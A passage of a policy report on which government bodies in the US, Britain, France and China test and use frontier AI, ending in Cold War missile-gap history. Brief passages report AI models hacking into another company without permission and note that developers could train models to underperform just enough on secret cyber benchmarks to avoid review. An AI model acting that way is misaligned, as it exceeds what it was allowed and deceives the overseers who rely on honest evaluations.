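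The weapons laboratories probably have the department's strongest general-purpose AI for classified work. After OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer, Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories can use it. Venado has 2,560 chips comparable to the H100, enough to run a commercial model for many users at once. Central Command acquired about one-ninetieth as many for its classified work in 2025.

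So in 2025 a civilian department could run a commercial reasoning model on secret material, using far more computing power than a major military command had, but the users were mainly weapons scientists. A diplomat or a White House adviser would gain nothing from Venado without an account on its network, the right clearance and permission to use the laboratories' data. The order's plan for a shared platform doesn't remove those barriers, because the law restricts much of the information about nuclear weapons to people who need it for their work.

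The department's AI could matter a great deal if a nuclear bomb went off and no state admitted responsibility. Another of the NNSA's Genesis challenges is to trace nuclear material, or the debris from a nuclear explosion, to its source more quickly. A model would compare the mixture of isotopes in a sample with measurements and simulations of known reactors and weapons. The president would want to know the bomb's source before deciding whether to retaliate, and the scientists best able to identify it would work for the Energy Department.

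## Who tests frontier models in the United States

Before a government relies on a company's frontier model, someone has to test what the model can do and how people could misuse it. At the start of 2026, CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department, was mainly responsible for this testing. By November the NSA had a leading role in testing, the director of national intelligence was in charge of AI policy, and CAISI's staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

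### CAISI's work and resources

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency that had once relied on the NSA to judge the DES cipher. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and gave more weight to security and competition with China.

Companies submit models to CAISI by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because finished models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals can hide abilities that an attacker might still be able to use. Experts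 from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow tests on classified computers.

CAISI had a budget of about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of it, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The total is about 3 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and Britain's testing institute has almost six times CAISI's budget. CAISI's staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But no company or government department has to act on their findings.

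The office also had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being brought in (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST became acting head.

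### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, most of which used the model to look for weaknesses in their own networks. Because Anthropic chose the recipients, an agency's access depended on its relations with the company as well as its resources.

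| Body | Main duty | Access to Mythos in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intercepting foreign communications and protecting secret networks | In use |
| CAISI | Testing AI models | Reportedly testing it |
| Treasury | Economic policy, including the safety of the financial system | Negotiating |
| CISA | Protecting civilian government networks and advising banks, power companies and other essential services | None, though Anthropic had briefed it |

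The NSA's access was awkward for the Pentagon, which was defending its ban on Anthropic in court. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources on the NSA's use of Mythos, one of whom said others in the Pentagon were using it too. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the ban covered Pentagon contracts but left civilian agencies free to do business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies therefore faced fewer legal obstacles than the NSA, but most were still negotiating when the NSA was already using the model.

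Budget size doesn't explain which agencies got access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is much larger than CAISI but lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos. The White House had proposed cutting CISA's budget by up to $707 million, about 47 times CAISI's entire budget. CISA had already lost more than a third of its staff, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the administration had shifted influence over policy to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross runs a White House office of a few dozen people and was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies.

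CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic, and the NSA had an obvious use for a model that could break into computers. Defense One (2026) quotes a supporter of the NSA's access as saying "it would be insane not to do that". CISA, which defends the networks that such a model could attack, had an equally good use for it. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had delayed its access.

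### The dispute over a new testing centre

Because of Mythos, many officials came to believe that the government should examine such models before companies released them, but they disagreed about who should do it. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The director's office is civilian, though several of those agencies, including the NSA, belong to the Pentagon. Supporters of the plan argued that a model able to attack software by itself was a matter for intelligence agencies.

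Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if spy agencies tested them, and that other countries would see the tests as part of an American weapons programme. One person told Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku that the argument was a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). Much as Allison and Halperin would have predicted, the department responsible for business talked about companies' trust, while the security officials talked about threats.

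The industry was divided over government review of AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured voluntary vetting. A group close to the industry wanted no new review. The group included Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Some officials wanted to go further than either side. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the review he wanted to the approval of new drugs, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

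Trump planned to sign an executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but called it off a few hours before the ceremony, after Sacks telephoned to object. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". By then NIST had also removed the announcement of CAISI's three new agreements from its website, and the staff who took it down had been given no reason.

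### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA was to issue binding instructions on defending civilian agencies' networks. CISA, which had not had access to Mythos six weeks earlier, was also to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

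The three bodies also had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The process would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult Cairncross as well as the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials as appropriate. Commerce, acting through NIST, has a right to be consulted on the process in general, but the order doesn't list it among those consulted on this determination, and it doesn't mention CAISI.

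A developer can ask whether a new model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Partners often receive a model before the public does, so this period can end before public release, although some news reports described it as 30 days before public release. Developers and the government would choose the partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

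The signed order gave Commerce a slightly larger role than the draft Trump had rejected. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds that the new version added the Commerce Secretary to those consulted and cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. This comparison is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's earlier report that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate.

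Later in June, the government used a much stronger power than any in the order when it placed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took the models off the market until Anthropic had improved their security. Commerce had formal authority over the decision. Its own testing body, CAISI, seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

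### Less publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

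On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside it and to publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Secrecy would therefore deprive American companies of information they could use when choosing a model.

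CAISI still published some findings. In July, it and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites that assessment but complains that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study that subject and publish results where appropriate.

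The White House finished the new testing framework by the August deadline, but it classified the benchmarks and thresholds and declined to release the rest. An official said the White House would not necessarily share material with everyone just because it was unclassified, The Next Web reports. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. Smaller developers knew much less, and Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

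There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, or just badly enough to avoid review. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the rest of the framework, which the government had not classified.

### Control moves to the White House

In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force he called the Super Intelligence Force, which would coordinate AI policy across the government. Its other members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

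Clayton's appointment put an intelligence official in charge of AI policy five months after Cairncross's office had proposed a testing centre under the same post. The task force was not that centre, and had 120 days to make recommendations. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports Kupor's comment that the recommendations might divide AI regulation among several agencies. It also reports that Commerce was still managing the voluntary reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce therefore still did the everyday work, although the NSA had authority over the threshold.

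Commerce's control over its own testers was weaker. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce. A Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

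In November, two former government officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Their account fits the October plan but doesn't establish how much control the White House had. CAISI remained part of Commerce and had no permanent director.

Critics feared the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen, because no law establishes the office, so it has little protection from the officials who give it influence.

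### Defence and civilian testers

The NSA has advantages in testing whether models can help with cyberattacks. To judge whether a model would help a foreign intelligence service break into an American network, testers need to know what that service can already do and which flaws it exploits. Much of that information is secret. The NSA collects it, employs people cleared to see it, and owns computers approved to hold it. A civilian office using only public data could underestimate the danger of a model that made a little-known kind of attack much easier.

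Those advantages are a reason to involve the NSA, but it doesn't have to be in charge. CAISI's agreements already allow classified tests, and TRAINS brings in experts from other agencies. The NSA could supply staff and secret data to an evaluation led by CAISI, if CAISI had enough people with security clearances to understand the results.

A civilian tester can also cover a wider range of risks. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. They also don't measure whether a model stays under its users' control, including whether it will hack without permission. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models.

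Trust in the NSA is harder to assess. A company might worry that the NSA would exploit a flaw its model had found instead of disclosing it, and foreign customers might worry even more. Commerce had predicted that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies took over, but they did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped review a framework in which the NSA sets the threshold, and this autumn AI companies reported their advances in cryptography to both the NSA and CAISI. This is only weak evidence against Commerce's prediction, because Commerce kept managing the reviews and the proposed intelligence centre did not open.

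The best arrangement is probably close to what Budd requested. The NSA would provide secret knowledge of cyberattacks, while CAISI would test for other dangers and publish what it safely can. This would require a stronger CAISI. When Congress divided responsibility for computer security in a similar way in 1987, NIST had too few experts to question the NSA's advice.

### What funding explains

The June order provided no new money for its tasks. The only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which the Pentagon pays. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

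A 60-day deadline with no new money favours an agency that already has staff and computers. The NSA's leaked budget request for 2013 was about 720 times CAISI's 2026 funding. CAISI could not have hired and cleared enough people to build a large classified testing programme in two months. Because the work was urgent and secret, CAISI's small budget mattered more, and the NSA's past funding gave it a strong claim to the task.

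Funding explains much less about how the other bodies gained their roles. The Treasury had no testing organisation comparable to CAISI, but Bessent was close to the decisions, and Lawfare suggests that his "outsized" influence may be why the department received its role. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Cairncross's small office led much of the drafting. The order gave CISA important duties while the administration was trying to cut the agency's budget.

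More money would not have prevented several of CAISI's setbacks either. The White House could have removed Burns and paused the reports just as easily if the office had received $100 million. These events, especially the cancelled signing in May, fit well with Stephen Krasner's argument that presidents choose whom to listen to.

Some officials also acted against the apparent interests of their departments. James Q. Wilson's theory predicts that an agency head will guard a task from outsiders, but Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help run CAISI. Michael was wary of new regulation even though the Pentagon, through the NSA, stood to gain a larger role in reviewing models. Loyalty to the president or personal views about AI may have outweighed the interests of their departments.

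Congress has considered giving CAISI more money and a firmer legal position. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for it. In June, lawmakers tried to add close to that sum to a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule held them to the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. The Act would also establish CAISI in law and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Legal status would make it harder for a future administration to close the office, though companies could still refuse to submit their models.

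## Britain, France and China: three other arrangements

Britain and the United States each announced an AI testing institute in November 2023. Britain's now has more money and easier access to the head of government, and it has stayed outside the defence ministry. France built a well-funded AI agency inside its defence ministry. In China, companies train the best models and the armed forces adopt them.

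### A civilian tester in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak created as prime minister in early 2023. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes the department as an attempt to represent science and technology directly in cabinet, rather than through a business, education or culture ministry. The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that was already working in the department.

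DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute would test models, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. It would not regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model. A science ministry suits this work, since foreign governments and companies are likely to share more with it than with an army. The paper argues that only governments can test for some dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

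Britain brought secret knowledge into its civilian AI Security Institute (AISI) through partnerships and hiring. In February 2025 ministers announced that AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). In mid-2026 AISI listed Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, as its interim director. GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary, so it is a civilian agency, unlike the NSA. Part of the difference between Britain and the United States therefore comes from where each placed its signals intelligence agency within government.

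The institute had poor access to models at first. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not see developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. By 2026 the institute had agreements with the main frontier developers, had tested more than 30 models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). DSIT was describing its own success, but the figures are specific and come from an annual report to Parliament. The institute now tests the most powerful models before release (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), though its access still depends on the companies' consent.

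AISI is therefore mainly at the first of the five levels of capability, testing, though it has gone a little further for research. In 2025 its staff and EleutherAI, a non-profit group, removed dangerous biology from training data to see whether models trained on the rest would be harder to misuse. The models they trained had 6.9 billion weights, far too few to compete with a commercial model.

### British money, civilian and military

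| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | Testing and research |
| AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Continuing that work |
| AISI, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million, plus £60 million in October 2026 | Supporting British AI companies |
| UK Research and Innovation | £1.6 billion over four years | Civilian AI research |
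| Defence ministry | More than £1 billion | A "digital targeting web" linking sensors to weapons |

The yearly figures for AISI come from a spending plan by DSIT (2025), which describes the later sums as enough to maintain current operations. If that plan had stood, AISI would have had slightly less money each year to test increasingly expensive models. The extra money in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) equals two years of the planned budget.

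The Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025, has much more money than AISI but will not give the government a frontier model. Its fund invests in companies such as Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery business that grew out of Google DeepMind. The unit's whole £560 million would pay for about one and a half training runs like Grok 4's, with nothing left for the research beforehand. The main public AI computer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100 and would need about five years to repeat Grok 4's training. The £1.6 billion for research, the funder's largest investment area according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, will support many separate projects.

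The defence ministry's spending on AI is hard to work out. The ministry set up a Defence AI Centre in 2022 to help the services adopt the technology, but its research laboratory and many equipment programmes also pay for AI. The targeting web includes networks and ordinary software as well as AI. In September 2025 the ministry announced a £400 million contract with Google for cloud computing cut off from the public internet, where it could host models for secret work. These sums are large enough to suggest that defence has gone further than AISI in hosting AI. But the public record doesn't show which models the ministry runs, and AISI almost certainly knows more about what the newest ones can do.

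Civilian ministers sometimes push research towards defence. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, a publicly supported centre for AI research. He wanted it to concentrate on defence, national security and "sovereign" capabilities, and to redirect its other work accordingly. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down two months after the letter (Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*). This episode fits Allison and Halperin's theory badly, because the theory suggests that a technology minister would protect civilian research.

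### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the civil service (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Science went to the business department, and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the culture department.

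City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the idea began inside the Cabinet Office. If so, a department that gained from the change proposed it, much as the theory of bureaucratic politics predicts.

Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that after the reorganisation three departments will find it harder to coordinate than one did, and that the digital service had struggled to change other departments even when it was in the Cabinet Office. In September, more than seven weeks after the change, the government had still not settled where some of DSIT's functions would go (MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026)). Reports also disagree about who runs the Sovereign AI Fund. City AM places it in the business department,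 while Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* describes its governance as split between that department and the Cabinet Office.

AISI seems to have gained influence. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, including a warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked AI companies to be open with AISI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

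AISI, which has no power over the release of models, thus helped set the prime minister's public position in about a day. Its budget doesn't explain this well, since the defence ministry has far more money. Burnham chose to put AISI close to him and to listen to it, which supports Stephen Krasner's view that leaders decide whose advice counts. But AISI's expertise is in the risks of AI, so in a confrontation with another state, Burnham would still depend mostly on the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies to explain what the enemy was doing.

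### France's defence AI agency

France created its Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (AMIAD) on 1 May 2024. The agency answers directly to the armed forces minister, which should spare it some of the bargaining with the separate services and the ministry's procurement directorate. AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026) describes its job as turning experiments into systems that the forces can use. A presentation the agency gave two months after its creation, *Défense et IA 0.3* (2024), sums up the mission as putting AI into production.

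AMIAD planned to have 300 staff by 2026, with engineers at Bruz in Brittany and researchers at Palaiseau, near Paris. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces reported that AMIAD's hundredth engineer was about to join, ahead of schedule. The ministry also has 15 data and AI centres closer to the people who will use the systems.

AMIAD's budget is uncertain. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives it as €300 million, which is usually understood as a yearly figure. But France's military programming law for 2024 to 2030 sets aside €2 billion for defence AI, or about €286 million a year. Because the two yearly figures are so close, the €300 million probably covers the whole ministry's planned spending on AI, not just AMIAD's.

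A programming law also resembles an American authorisation more than an appropriation, because parliament still votes the money each year. According to an amendment proposed at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the €2 billion has to cover intelligence, cybersecurity, maintenance, navigation and imagery, with no fixed share for any of them. Its sponsors wanted €500 million reserved for AI that helps commanders, so they had a reason to stress the risk that it would be neglected. The yearly accounts don't settle how much goes to AI, because the €1.4 billion that the Sénat reports for defence innovation in 2026 also pays for quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and robotics.

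The best-documented result of this spending is Asgard, a supercomputer for classified AI. The ministry ordered it in 2024 from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms operator Orange. It is in a hardened military site near Paris and can train and run models that must not leave a secure environment (Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*). The ministry calls it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe. Few governments describe their secret computers, so outsiders can't easily check that claim.

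AMIAD gets much of its language technology from Mistral AI, France's leading developer of language models. The two signed a memorandum of understanding when the Palaiseau site opened. In December 2025 the ministry and Mistral signed a three-year framework agreement, which AMIAD manages (Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*). Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and installs others on customers' own machines. This lets AMIAD host and adapt a company's models with fewer restrictions than American companies usually impose, which puts AMIAD at the fourth level. It also has the equipment to train smaller models of its own. However, AMIAD gives up some capability by using Mistral's models, which are not as strong as the best American ones.

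There is good official evidence for Asgard and the contracts, but very little about whether AMIAD's systems work well for the soldiers and staff officers who use them.

The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, has since used the opening of AMIAD's new building in Bruz to declare defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, according to AASSDN's *L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. The wording could have legal consequences, because Article 346 of the EU's main treaty lets a member state depart from ordinary procurement rules to protect its essential security interests. A French civilian ministry that wanted to buy AI quickly would find it much harder to use that exception.

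### Civilian AI in France

French civilian computing reached the fifth level, training, before AMIAD existed. In 2022 an international research project called BigScience trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, on Jean Zay, a public research supercomputer near Paris. This took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training. The state later added 1,456 H100 chips to Jean Zay. These keep French researchers active in the field but don't bring them near the frontier, because repeating Grok 4's training on them would take about 19 years.

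Other civilian bodies work at lower levels. The government's digital directorate adapted open models to build Albert, an assistant for civil servants. INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, began in January 2025 as a partnership of existing public bodies under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry.

France has therefore kept some of its public AI capability outside defence. Its defence ministry is ahead mainly in classified work. Jean Zay serves open research, so French diplomats could not use it on classified cables.

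### How Chinese state money reaches AI

The Chinese state supports AI companies largely by investing in them. A central or local government puts money into a fund, whose managers raise more from banks and state-owned companies and then buy shares in start-ups. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. That is roughly a fifth of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, and the fund will divide it among many companies. Some cities also issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting computers.

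This money played a larger part in some of China's leading models than in others. Funds linked to several city governments invested in Z.ai, then called Zhipu. DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American companies in January 2025, relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by its founder. Outsiders can't identify any public budget decision that produced the DeepSeek model the Chinese army now asks for by name.

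China's state laboratories train models, but companies have overtaken them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a series of open language models called InternLM. It built Intern-S1, a larger scientific model released in 2025, by further training a model from the company Alibaba. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop the country's most capable models. The observatory is part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. It qualifies its conclusion with "to our knowledge", which is sensible because China publishes so little about secret programmes.

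The Chinese state has more control over testing than Britain or the United States does. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so the government doesn't necessarily learn from it whether a model could help with a cyberattack. But the rules give a civilian regulator legal authority over companies, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements.

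### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of using the same companies, universities and research for both the economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Most of the visible evidence looks like ordinary purchasing: a military unit publishes a request, suppliers bid, and the unit announces the winner. This differs from the view, sometimes held outside China, that every company must hand its technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A 2010 mobilisation law does, however, let the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency.

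The largest study of these announcements is CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from September 2025. It covers 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 of AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations, and closely examines the 338 that won more than once (Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*). CSET divided those 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either other group, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

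But CSET found that state-owned companies still lead military AI procurement. The two findings are compatible because the nontraditional vendors, who made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners, averaged only about three contracts each (764 in total). The number of contracts is also a poor guide to their value. And because the companies reported their own ownership, some may have state investors they didn't mention.

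Those notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. The best evidence for the period after that is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into military systems.

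The army can use these models cheaply because DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their weights. Its main expenses are computers, integration and staff. A military unit can download a model, run it on a closed network and adapt it without the developer's help. It needs no contract like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, so the developer has no easy way to enforce conditions. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a similar effect in industry, where open models let factories and logistics networks adopt AI at low cost and their use generates real-world data.

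Computers may be the hardest of these to get. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that PLA units have published requests for American chips. Reuters found that the PLA and its affiliates were still using and seeking Nvidia chips, including export-controlled models (Taipei Times, 2025).

### From tenders to working systems

The records show fairly clearly that the PLA buys systems built on commercial models and runs some of them itself. There is also direct evidence of the PLA adapting a model. In 2024, researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science and other institutions described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built by retraining an open model from the American company Meta.

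Evidence that the army trains large models of its own is weaker. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells threat intelligence, describes a patent application from a state-owned defence research institute. The institute proposed training a military language model on intercepted communications, satellite imagery, reports from human sources and other intelligence. It may never have built the model.

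Recorded Future also judges it very likely that the PLA has used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and BigScience for intelligence work. Governments can't reserve the open models they fund for their own departments, so if Recorded Future is right about BigScience, the PLA has benefited from a model that France trained on a civilian supercomputer.

Requests for proposals show what military officers want, but not whether suppliers delivered it. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and found some for facial and gait recognition, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and systems for psychological warfare. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records on subjects such as target recognition and battlefield decision support, and could not establish whether all the products they described existed.

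The notices probably leave out many of the PLA's most secret purchases. They also don't cover AI in the foreign ministry or the offices that serve Xi. The PLA could have better tools than the diplomats, or the leadership could have the same models on its own computers, and the public evidence can't show which is true.

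## Who informed the president in Cold War crises

The Cold War offers better evidence of what happens when one department can find out more than the others. That department gains an information advantage, which is the influence that comes from telling the leader more than its rivals can, or telling the leader sooner. The US Air Force had this advantage on Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961, and its estimates were far too high. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, several departments each controlled part of what President John F. Kennedy could see and do.

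### The missile gap

In the 1950s the armed services were responsible for estimating Soviet military strength. National Security Council directives confined the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-published collection of essays and documents. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, issued national estimates on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, but the office that drafted them depended almost entirely on the Air Force for its analysis of long-range bombers and missiles.

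The Air Force first overestimated the number of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of a new bomber called the Bison. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice that many. They projected future output from the floor space of the Moscow factory and how much production usually speeds up as workers gain experience. The 1956 national estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

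Edward Proctor, who ran economic intelligence at the CIA, could check this because the agency was allowed to study Soviet military spending, which gave his staff access to the attachés' photographs. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The tail numbers in the photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made, and the dates left no time to build the missing ones. So the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, about half as many as the Air Force thought.

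The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and the two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. That November, the national estimate no longer predicted a large bomber force. It predicted up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961, and critics of President Eisenhower called the difference the missile gap. In a history of the episode that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that the analysts had no solid evidence for the 500 missiles and had carried the number over from the bomber estimate.

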